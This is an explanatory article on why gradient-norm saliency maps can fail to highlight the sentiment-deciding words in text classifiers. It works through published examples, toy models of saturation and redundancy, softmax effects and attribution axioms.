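# Why gradient-norm saliency can miss the words that decide a sentiment prediction

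## What is gradient-norm saliency?

Gradient-norm saliency is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. For a text classifier, it scores each word by the size of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the vector that represents the word. A large score means that a small change to that vector would change the output a lot. Software usually displays the scores as a saliency map, or heatmap, with darker shading behind higher-scoring words.

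Sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text's opinion as favourable or unfavourable, is a common test for saliency maps because people can usually point to the words that decide the answer. A recurring complaint in this setting is that the maps highlight neutral words rather than the deciding phrase. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", where the gradient highlights "a" and "movie". The evidence on how often this happens, and in which models, is mixed.

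### From a sentence to a probability

In the one-sentence review "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb", the sentiment-bearing word, the one that expresses the judgement, is "superb". Most of the other words are setup words, which come before the judgement and introduce an expectation ("I went in expecting very little") or the subject ("this film"). A reader would guess the label correctly from "superb" alone, but might well guess wrong from only the first six words.

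A classifier's tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of rarer words. The sentence has twelve tokens if no word is split. An embedding table then maps each token to its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training. The rest of the network handles only vectors.

The layers that follow combine the twelve embeddings. Two designs are common in saliency research. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the tokens in order and carries a running memory forward. BERT, a language model from Google, is a transformer, a network whose attention mechanism lets every position draw on all the others. In both designs, the last layer outputs a logit, a raw class score that can take any value. With two classes and a single logit $f$, the sigmoid function $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5,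 and a logit of 4 gives about 0.98.

Most of the test sentences come from two collections of movie reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), whose two-class version is called SST-2, consists of single sentences, while IMDB consists of whole reviews. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports an average length of 20 tokens for SST-2 inputs and about ten times that for IMDB inputs.

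### The score, step by step

The analyst first chooses a target class $c$, normally the class that the model predicted. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then yields the gradient of that class's logit $f_c$ with respect to each embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$:

$$\mathbf{g}_i = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_n)$$

Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and we consider changes to the input. Entry $j$ of $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the rate at which the logit would change if number $j$ in the embedding of token $i$ changed and everything else stayed the same.

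The running sentence yields twelve such vectors, and the last step reduces each to a single number for the heatmap. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, describe the whole procedure for BERT on SST-2. They take the gradient of the correct class's logit and compute its L2 norm for each token. If the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, they give the word its highest fragment score.

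The L2 norm is one of several reductions. The table applies four of them to two invented three-dimensional gradients, $(3, -4, 0)$ for "film" and $(3, 3, 2)$ for "superb".

| Reduction | Formula | "film" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_j \lvert g_{ij} \rvert$ | 7 | 8 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$ | 5 | 4.69 |
| Squared L2 norm | $\sum_j g_{ij}^2$ | 25 | 22 |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_{ij}$ | −0.33 | 2.67 |

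"Gradient norm" properly refers to the L1 or the L2 norm. The two can rank tokens differently, as they do here, because the L2 norm gives more weight to a few large entries. The squared L2 norm is not strictly a norm, since doubling the vector quadruples the score, but it ranks tokens exactly as the L2 norm does and exaggerates the gaps between them. The signed mean is a different kind of score that can be negative. Large entries of opposite sign cancel in it, so "film" ends up near zero even though the logit is very sensitive to its embedding. All four scores are in use or easy to find in code. Bastings and colleagues trace the L1 norm, or the equivalent mean of absolute values, to the first paper on the method for text, the L2 norm to evaluations from 2018 and 2019, and the signed mean to work from 2021. The method can pass or fail a test depending on which score is used.

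If one token's embedding changes by a small $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the logit changes by approximately $\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. Among all changes of a given small length $\varepsilon$, the one that points along $\mathbf{g}_i$ raises the logit most, by approximately $\varepsilon \lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert_2$. The score $\lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert_2$ is therefore the steepest rate at which the logit can change as that token's embedding moves. The direction of steepest change does not necessarily lead to the embedding of a real word.

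Because a norm has no sign, the score doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. In a two-class model with a single logit $f$ for "positive", the logit for "negative" is $-f$. Switching the target class reverses the sign of every gradient but leaves every norm unchanged, so both classes get the same saliency map. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, gives an example. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" flipped the prediction from negative to positive and changed the signed scores substantially, but the L2 gradient norms stayed almost the same.

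Some implementations differentiate the probability instead of the logit. In the single-logit model, this multiplies every gradient in a sentence by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. The saliency scores are therefore smaller when the model is confident, but their order within the sentence stays the same. With several logits, the order can change, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the other classes.

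The method takes little compute. It needs one forward pass to get the prediction and one backward pass to get the gradients for all tokens at once. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that a single line of code is enough in a framework such as TensorFlow. Occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time and records the change in output, takes $n+1$ forward passes for $n$ tokens, or thirteen for the running sentence.

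### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this from the effect the word had on the prediction. They call that effect "saliency", but "contribution" is clearer because sensitivity scores also appear in saliency maps. A token's contribution is how much of the output is due to its presence, compared with a stated alternative. The definition has to include the alternative because the contribution depends on it. "Superb" contributes more when compared with a blank than with "good", and more still when compared with "dreadful".

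A very simple classifier keeps the two quantities apart. Suppose that it averages the twelve embeddings and multiplies the average by a fixed weight vector $\mathbf{w}$:

$$f = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i + b$$

The gradient with respect to every embedding is $\mathbf{w}/12$, so the model is equally sensitive to every position. All twelve tokens receive the same gradient norm, and the saliency map is a uniform grey. But the tokens contribute different amounts to the logit, and one word decides the outcome. Replacing a vector of zeros with the embedding of token $i$ adds $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i / 12$ to the logit, which in a well-trained model would be large for "superb" and close to zero for "went".

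Real networks are not linear, and their gradients do vary from token to token. But non-linearity adds another way for a token's gradient to differ from its contribution to the output, called saturation. This happens when a strong input pushes a function to its flat part, where the gradient is near zero. The input may account for the entire rise in the output, yet a further small change to it has almost no effect. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial warns that users have no simple way to tell such a token from an irrelevant one, since both get a score near zero.

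Other methods use gradients to estimate contribution. Gradient × input takes the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, which gives a signed score. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

People nearly always read a heatmap as a map of contributions. They take dark shading on "superb" to mean that the model called the review positive because of that word, rather than that small changes to the word's vector would affect the prediction. The confusion is old. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the derivative as a measure of how sensitive the decision is to one dimension of an embedding, and in the same sentence described it as showing how much that dimension contributes.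 The paper later warned that first derivatives only roughly approximate individual contributions and may fail in highly non-linear cases.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can also be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model used, or by its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. If one director's films happen to get praise in the training reviews, a classifier may learn to rely on his name. A map that highlights the name is then faithful, even though it looks wrong. Readers would find a map that highlights "superb" more convincing, but it would mislead them about what the classifier used.

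Bastings and colleagues show how hard it is to judge saliency scores by eye. They ran four methods on one SST-2 sentence and one BERT model. The L2 gradient norm and LIME both gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked copies of the text. Gradient × input gave the same token the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had tied certain names to a label could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

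Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. In a deletion test, they remove or mask tokens in order of their score and measure how the prediction changes. In a planted-token test, they add an artificial token that decides the label to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the map ranks it first. They test plausibility by comparing the map with human judgements. Chiang and Lee, for example, asked crowd workers to mark the important words in SST-2 sentences and compared these with each method's top-scoring words.

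Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to understand or repair a model needs faithfulness above all, since the model's reasoning need not match human intuition. In practice, readers tend to assume that a map is faithful and check only whether it is plausible. The map seems to work if "superb" is dark and seems broken if "went" is dark, but neither observation shows what the model used. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial also cites research finding that people tend to trust salience values too much.

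### Origin and present use

The method came to text from computer vision. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of an image classifier's unnormalised class score with respect to every pixel, and for colour images kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. It credited a 2010 paper with a similar technique. The paper justified the method by analogy with a linear model, in which each pixel has its own weight and the size of the weight indicates the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but its derivative at a given image gives the weights of a local linear approximation, and a large weight means that a small change to the pixel is enough to affect the score. The analogy is weaker for text. In the averaging classifier above, every token shares one weight vector, so the size of the weights cannot distinguish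 "superb" from "went".

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, adapted the idea to IMDB reviews to extract the most important sentences. They inverted the model's prediction, treated the result as the true label, and took the gradient of the resulting loss. A word's score was the absolute value of the dot product between this gradient and the word's embedding. Histories of gradient saliency often cite the paper, but its score is a precursor of gradient × input, not a gradient norm.

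Li and colleagues used a method closer to the present one. They trained three recurrent networks, two of them LSTMs, on SST. This dataset has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases, including single words, from 11,855 sentences. Their heatmaps had one row per word and one cell for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, shaded by the absolute value of the derivative. Summing the values in a row gives the L1 norm of that word's gradient.

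Gradient saliency is still in everyday use. The Learning Interpretability Tool offers "Grad L2 Norm" beside gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME. It displays the gradient norm on a purple scale from 0 to 1 and uses two colours for the signed methods. Its tutorial recommends the gradient norm as easy and fast, and advises users to compare several methods. Research papers mostly include gradient saliency as a baseline for new methods to outperform. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with IMDB sentiment among the tasks. Basu and Chakraborty evaluate it on seven language models, using both SST-2 and IMDB. In machine translation, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) also describes saliency as the magnitude of the gradient and combines the values for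 each dimension into one score per token. Results tables often list the method simply as "Gradient", which could mean any of the four reductions, so two papers that report on it may have tested different scores.

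## Which words does it highlight in sentiment classifiers?

The earliest published gradient heatmaps for sentiment classifiers mostly mark the right word. Later ones, often from papers that propose a competing method, mark a name, a piece of punctuation, or words of praise in a negative review.

### Three sentences with "hate"

Li and colleagues drew saliency maps for three sentences whose negative label comes from the word "hate". They used a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which runs one LSTM over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left. On SST's two-class task, the three networks classified 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% of sentences correctly. The table shows where saliency was highest.

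| Sentence | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate the movie" | "hate", less sharply than the others | "hate" | "hate", with almost nothing elsewhere |
| "I hate the movie that I saw last night" | "hate", with a lot on unrelated words | "hate" | "hate" |
| "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" | only the second clause | the first clause | "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" |

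The method works on the first two sentences. In the longer one, "hate" is seven or eight processing steps from the end, but its gradient still stands out in all three networks.

The third sentence is an early and clear case of the gradient missing the deciding words. In the simple recurrent network, the map shows nothing for "I hate the movie". Li and colleagues used two predictions to show that this clause still changed the answer. The network classified the whole sentence as very negative, but it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive. The first clause's lower scores therefore can't be explained by its having faded from the network's memory by the end of the sentence. The paper's warning about highly non-linear models comes from this case.

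Even so, the map did not favour neutral words, since the clause it highlighted also contains a sentiment word, "interesting". The LSTM was trained on the same data, but its map highlighted the first clause, so whether the gradient highlighted the deciding words depended on the network.

### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues set out to extend layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to LSTMs, and compared it with gradient-norm saliency. They applied both methods to all 2,210 sentences of the SST test set, using a bidirectional LSTM released by Li and colleagues that chooses among five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". The gradient method scores each word by its squared L2 gradient norm. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among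 the words, whose scores can be positive or negative.

The paper shows maps for 21 sentences, with the true class as the target. When the target was "very negative", the gradient gave comparatively high scores to "thrilling" in "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be", "master" in "the master of disaster", and "must-see" in a sentence about crossing a film off a must-see list. When the target was "very positive", it gave a comparatively high score to "difficult" in "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre". The paper concludes that the method does not clearly distinguish words that support the target class from words that oppose it.

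A norm has no sign, so it could not have made that distinction. But the method did mark "thrilling" and "must-see", which both matter to sentiment. Marking "must-see" may even be a success, because the network wrongly classified that sentence as "very positive" and the word is a likely cause of the error. The LRP map also marked "must-see list", but its colour showed that the phrase was evidence against "very negative". Other maps mark both relevant and irrelevant words. In a sentence that begins "a film so tedious that it is impossible to care", the shading falls on "tedious", "impossible" and "care", but also on the later noun "boast".

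Arras and colleagues then ranked the words of the whole test set by their scores for the target "very positive".

| | Squared gradient norm | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly |
| Ten lowest | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |

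The lowest gradient scores all belong to stop words, which are very common and carry little meaning on their own, or to fragments such as the "ca" of "can't". This contradicts the claim that the gradient norm always favours generic words. The word "a", which the gradient highlighted in Basu and Chakraborty's example of the "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", is near the bottom here. If the lists rank single occurrences, as the paper's description suggests, the finding is stronger, because a word as common as "of" has hundreds of chances to reach the top ten, yet no stop word appears there. The lists are less informative about setup words such as "film" or "expecting", which appear at neither end.

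The top words on the gradient list are harder to justify as signs of positive sentiment. "Milestone" and "insight" could come from praise, but "lackadaisical" and "disorienting" sound like criticism, and "wall" and "soldier" express no judgement. The paper describes these as words with a strong meaning that is not necessarily positive.

The list may be less strange than it looks. It compares raw scores across sentences, and some sentences have larger gradients throughout, so a word's place depends partly on the sentence it came from. "Wall" is also among the top ten for LRP. Since both methods rank this odd word highly in the same network, the network itself may have learned something odd about it.

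### Beginnings and ends of sentences

Setup words usually come early, so a method that favoured them should put most of its shading on the openings of sentences. To measure where the scores fall, Arras and colleagues divided each of the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words (half the test set) into ten equal intervals. For both the gradient and LRP, they added up the scores in each interval and scaled the totals to sum to one. They used absolute values for LRP so that positive and negative scores would not cancel.

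Most of the total score fell in the second half of the sentences, except when the target class was "neutral". The authors tentatively suggest that a longer review sentence tends to open with the film's subject or genre and give its strong judgements towards the end. If they are right, the scores give more weight to the judgement than to the setup, contrary to the usual complaint.

However, the authors did not mark where the judgement stood in each sentence, so a word's position could also have influenced its score. The results for the "neutral" target suggest that it had some influence, because the scores gathered at both ends of the sentence, where the two LSTMs finish (the left-to-right one at the last word and the right-to-left one at the first). But position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The right-to-left LSTM finishes at the opening words whatever the target is, yet for the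 other targets the openings still scored lower than the endings. The authors were also surprised that the scores from the left-to-right LSTM were spread more smoothly than those from the right-to-left one, because nothing in the design treats the two directions differently.

Saliency maps for politeness classification show the same mixture. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applied first-derivative saliency to a neural network that classifies Wikipedia requests as polite or impolite. In one request, the greeting "hey" got little weight and "thanks for" got more. In another, "please" and "could you" got some weight, but "help" got much more than either. According to the paper, this is because asking for help presumably reduces the social distance between Wikipedia's users, though a reader who expected the map to mark polite phrases would call the result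 a miss. The paper may be right, but the map alone cannot show whether the classifier treated "help" as polite or was merely sensitive to it.

### Word swaps and the name "Eastwood"

The tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool tries three altered versions of "a sometimes tedious film" on a small SST-2 classifier. Changing "tedious" to "exciting" flipped the prediction but hardly changed the gradient norms. Changing "sometimes" to "often" left the prediction negative and also hardly changed the gradient-based scores. With both changes, the classifier was only slightly more confident than with "exciting" alone, but the scores from every method, including the gradient norm, differed substantially from those for the original sentence. Adding "often" to the "exciting" version therefore changed the gradient-norm map a lot but the prediction very little. The tutorial calls the gradient-norm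 results comparatively inconclusive and bases its reading of the example on LIME and integrated gradients.

If "tedious" has a high score in the first sentence and "exciting" has an equally high score in the second, the map is right both times, even though it looks the same. The swap therefore does not show that the map missed the word.

The tutorial also examines a negative review of a film with a female lead. The key words across the gradient norm, integrated gradients and LIME included "hampered" and "lifetime-channel", which fit the negative label, but also "actress" and "her", both of which the gradient norm weighted significantly. The tutorial tested whether the classifier was using the performer's gender by replacing "actress" with "actor" and "her" with "his". The prediction stayed negative with about the same confidence, and the saliency scores barely changed. For this sentence,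 at least, highlighting "actress" and "her" did not mean that the performer's gender had influenced the prediction.

In the SST-2 sentence that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, the name "eastwood" had the highest gradient norm of any token. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, also ranked the name first. This agreement is some evidence that the classifier did respond to the name, so the gradient map may be right to highlight it even though a name expresses no judgement.

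### Language models with a prompt

Recent studies apply the method to large language models, which classify a review by generating a word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, instructed Llama and Mistral models to respond only with "Positive" or "Negative", so the explanation concerns the logit of that word. They rescaled each method's scores to the same average, so that no map would be darker overall than another, and printed the maps for two reviews.

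The first review, from IMDB, opens with the remark that there is "very little positive" to say about the film. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention weights, highlighted the whole phrase. Raw attention highlighted only "positive", which alone would suggest the wrong label. Huang and Chan report that saliency, which they call "vanilla gradients", did not focus on the key phrase at all.

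The paper treats "very little positive" as the key phrase, but the same review also calls the hero unconvincing, the plot silly and the film dull. Any of these words could have helped produce the answer "Negative". A saliency map can therefore miss the key phrase and still highlight other words that the model used. The paper's figures give this some support. On a measure of how well the highlighted words preserve the model's output, saliency scored 0.26 for this review, behind Grad-ELLM at 0.37 but ahead of attention at 0.15.

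The second review praises a television comedy and ends with a smiley. Huang and Chan say their method finds "10/10" and ":)", and they criticise attention and saliency for marking the token ".:)", arguing that the punctuation mark doesn't help the prediction. But the tokenizer had joined the full stop to the smiley, and a gradient norm for the token cannot separate the two. Their more serious criticism is that saliency gave little weight to the words and symbols that expressed approval.

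### What selected examples can show

The stop words at the bottom of the SST ranking show that gradients don't always favour generic words, and the simple recurrent network's heatmap of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" shows that deciding words don't always stand out. But neither result shows how often the method fails. Even if it put the wrong word first in only 5% of sentences, an author could choose from about 110 bad heatmaps in the SST test set alone.

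The authors also chose their examples for different reasons. Li and colleagues wanted sentences with an obvious sentiment word. Arras and colleagues were presenting their own method, as were Huang and Chan, and the tutorial was meant to encourage readers to compare several methods. The examples cannot be combined into a failure rate, because they come from different networks and use different versions of the score.

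No published study appears to count how often setup words like "expecting" outrank sentiment words like "superb" in gradient-norm maps. The nearest work, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025), did not cover sentiment. It measured two kinds of bias in attribution methods, a preference for certain words and a preference for certain positions. It tested two transformers, first on artificial data with a pseudo-random classification task and then on natural text, where the task was to detect causal relations. Models that scored high on one kind of bias scored low on the other.

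SST would make such a count possible, because it has sentiment labels for single words. A researcher could record how often the word with the largest gradient norm is one that annotators labelled positive or negative, but would need to compare that rate with chance. "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb" has twelve tokens, and if "superb" is the only one counted as sentiment-bearing, a random ranking puts another token first eleven times out of twelve. Scoring with single-word labels would also give the wrong answer for some phrases. In "very little positive", a map would get credit for marking "positive", the one word in the phrase that suggests the wrong label.

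## Why can the deciding word receive a small gradient?

In the simple recurrent network's saliency map of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the clause that changed the prediction got almost no shading. Two toy classifiers, small enough to work through by hand, show how this can happen, though neither is a realistic model of BERT or an LSTM.

Both start from the same number for each token, $s_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$, where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1 that points towards positive sentiment. This number measures how far the embedding lies in that direction. In "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb", suppose that $s$ is 3 for "superb", −0.5 for "little", and 0 for the other ten tokens.

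### Toy 1: equal gradients for unequal words

Toy 1 is the averaging classifier described earlier, without its constant term:

$$f = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i = \frac{3 - 0.5}{12} = 0.208$$

The logit is above zero, so the label is positive. Relative to a vector of zeros, "superb" contributes 0.25, "little" contributes −0.042 and "film" contributes nothing. Without "superb", the logit would be −0.042 and the label would be negative. But all twelve tokens have the same gradient norm, 0.083.

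Trained networks can have the same problem. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two numbers from a longer sequence. Each input vector had two entries, the first for the numbers to be added and the second for irrelevant numbers. A network can solve the task by summing the first entries and ignoring the second. The derivative with respect to the first entry is then 1 at every position, including those that hold irrelevant numbers, so the gradient norm can't locate the two numbers to be added. The paper leaves the gradient norm out of its results for this task because it performed poorly. The paper doesn't explain why it did, but Toy 1 predicts this failure.

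### Toy 2: a word on the flat part of a curve

Toy 2 passes each word through the tanh function before adding up the results:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \tanh(s_i)$$

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is steepest at zero and almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Its slope at $s$ is $1 - \tanh^2(s)$, so by the chain rule the gradient for token $i$ is $(1 - \tanh^2(s_i))\,\mathbf{w}$. Since $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, the norm of this gradient equals the slope at $s_i$.

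| Word | $s$ | Contribution, $\tanh(s)$ | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| "little" | −0.5 | −0.462 | 0.786 |
| "film" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logit is 0.533, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.63 for "positive". Without "superb", the logit would be −0.462 and the probability 0.39, so this word decides the label. Yet the gradient norm of "film" is about a hundred times that of "superb". The other nine neutral tokens also score 1, so "superb" ranks last of the twelve.

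In Toy 2, each word's gradient norm is one minus the square of its contribution. The heatmap therefore reverses the order readers expect, making the most influential words the palest. Even a less extreme word with $s = 1$ would contribute 0.762 but have a norm of only 0.42, still well below that of "film".

The inversion depends on where the function is flat. Suppose we replace tanh with a function that is zero up to $s = 1$ and then rises with a slope of 1. "Superb" now contributes 2 and has a gradient norm of 1, while "film" and "little" both have a norm of 0, so the map picks out the right word. In the ranking of SST words by Arras, Montavon and colleagues, stop words such as "of" and "a" had the lowest gradient norms. That fits this second function better than Toy 2, where such words would have the highest norms. Toy 2 therefore shows that saturation can invert a map, but it doesn't show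 that this usually happens.

### When the final probability saturates

Saturation can also occur at the last step, when the classifier turns its logit into a probability. With a single logit, every gradient shrinks by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so the ranking stays the same. In Toy 2 the factor is 0.233, which gives gradients of 0.0023 for "superb", 0.183 for "little" and 0.233 for "film". A confident prediction from a single logit therefore can't explain why a neutral word outranks the deciding one, because that requires some words to saturate more than others.

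Many classifiers instead have one logit per class and use a softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the resulting probability. In the notation used here, with $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, their formula becomes

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c - \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_k \right)$$

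The gradient of a probability thus depends on the differences between the logits' gradients, and any part that those gradients share cancels out. Suppose that moving the embedding of "film" along $\mathbf{w}$ raises the positive and negative logits equally, at a rate of 2, while the same move for "superb" raises the positive logit and lowers the negative logit, each at a rate of 1. In a map of the positive logit, "film" scores 2 and "superb" scores 1. If the probability of "positive" is 0.9, then in a map of that probability "film" scores 0 and "superb" scores $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.18$. The logit map ranks "film" first even though moving its embedding along $\mathbf{w}$ does not change the probability.

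Lerma and Lucas point out that the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every review but very different logit maps. For this reason, they generally prefer gradients of probabilities, but they accept that logits may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Their example comes from an image classifier. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for another kind of image heatmap, and explains that the subtraction removes regions that belong to a competing class.

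With more than two classes, the formula also changes which comparison the map reflects. Suppose a five-class SST model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "very positive", 0.38 to "positive" and 0.02 to the other three classes together. The comparison with "positive" then gets 95% of the weight in the sum, so the map could score an intensifier such as "very", which separates strong praise from mild praise, higher than the word that separates praise from criticism.

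### Words for and against the label

Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" ($s = -3$) in Toy 2 would change the word's contribution from 0.995 to −0.995 but leave its gradient norm at 0.0099. The two words would look the same on the heatmap even though they have opposite effects on the logit.

In both toy models, the gradient of every word is a positive multiple of $\mathbf{w}$, and "superb" and "dreadful" have the same gradient vector, so the sign that distinguishes them is missing even before we take the norm. The gradient gives the direction in which the logit rises. Whether a word supports the label depends on where its embedding already lies along that direction, which we can't tell from the gradient alone.

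Arras and colleagues took SST sentences that a bidirectional LSTM had misclassified and removed up to three words from each, starting with those that scored lowest for the true class. A signed method should give the lowest scores to words that oppose the true class, so removing them should correct some of the errors. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and the best occlusion method scores 100, the squared gradient norm scored −18. Arras and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a low norm is more likely to mark a stop word than a word that contradicts the label. An unsigned score could hardly have passed this test, so the result is little evidence of whether the highest scores fall on the right words.

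### Several words for one judgement

Reviewers often express the same opinion more than once. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the resulting problem with a network of two inputs, $i_1$ and $i_2$:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

For the sentence "this superb film is brilliant", let $i_1 = 1$ indicate that "superb" is present and $i_2 = 1$ that "brilliant" is present. The inputs sum to 2, so $h$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1 and $y$ unchanged, so both gradients are zero. Removing one word lowers the sum to 1, which also leaves $y$ unchanged, and $y$ falls to 0 only when both words are removed. The two words together determine the output, but each scores zero under both the gradient and a test that deletes one word at a time.

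The example also shows how networks without tanh can saturate. The function $\max(0, u)$, called a ReLU, is flat when its input is below zero and rises steadily above zero. Strong praise pushes the input below zero, so the ReLU outputs 0, and the next layer subtracts this from 1 to give 1.

A neutral word can outrank the two words of praise only if it affects the output by another route. If the presence of "film" added 0.05 to $y$, its gradient would be 0.05, and it would rank first on the map despite contributing only 0.05 of a total of 1.05.

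A deciding word can also receive a small gradient when the model needs two words together, as it might for "not recommend". Suppose the output is the smaller of two signals, with values of 1 and 3. Setting either signal to zero brings the output to zero, but the gradient is 1 for the smaller signal and 0 for the larger. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to compare two ways of dividing credit between inputs, and conclude that the choice between them is somewhat subjective. In such cases, there may be no single correct saliency map to judge the gradient against.

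Redundancy might explain why the gradient highlighted "a" and "movie" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", since removing any one adjective might barely change the prediction while the other two remain. A researcher could test this by cutting the sentence to a single adjective and checking whether that adjective's gradient norm rises. Long IMDB reviews can repeat praise or criticism more than single SST sentences can, so the problem should be worse in them.

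### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the saturation argument into an axiom, Sensitivity(a), which they propose every attribution method should satisfy. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, the method must give that feature a non-zero score. The name is confusing because the gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense but violates the axiom.

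"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The input causes the entire rise, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which all embeddings are zero vectors, and says that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. This gives some support to the assumption in Toy 2 that "film" lies near zero, where tanh is steepest.

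But the axiom is a weak requirement. Replacing only "superb" with a zero vector changes Toy 2's prediction, so "superb" must have a non-zero score. Its score is 0.0099 because the curve never becomes completely flat, so the method satisfies the axiom even though it ranks the deciding word last. Toy 1 satisfies it too, and so would any map that gave every word in every sentence the same positive score. The axiom also doesn't cover redundancy. Removing only "superb" from the two-word network leaves the prediction unchanged, so the axiom doesn't require "superb" to have a non-zero score there.

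A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any variable the function does not depend on. It permits the high score for "film", because Toy 2 does depend on that word's embedding, even though the embedding's present value adds nothing to the output. Gradient norms do violate a stronger property, completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. In Toy 2 that difference is 0.533, while the twelve gradient norms add up to 10.80.

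Sundararajan and colleagues also claim that, in practice, violating the axiom causes gradients to focus on irrelevant features. Their evidence is an image of a fireboat, and the map they criticise there multiplies the gradients by the pixel values. For their two text models, a question classifier and a translation system, they show results only for integrated gradients. Violating the axiom is a real defect, but the paper doesn't establish how often it makes a gradient-norm map of a sentence misleading.

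### Saturation in trained text models

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan provide more direct evidence in an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They studied an LSTM that predicts the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each of 20 passages, they multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by a factor $\alpha$ that rose from 0 to 1. In nearly every passage, the probability of the next word started near zero, fluctuated at intermediate values of $\alpha$, and levelled off as $\alpha$ approached 1.

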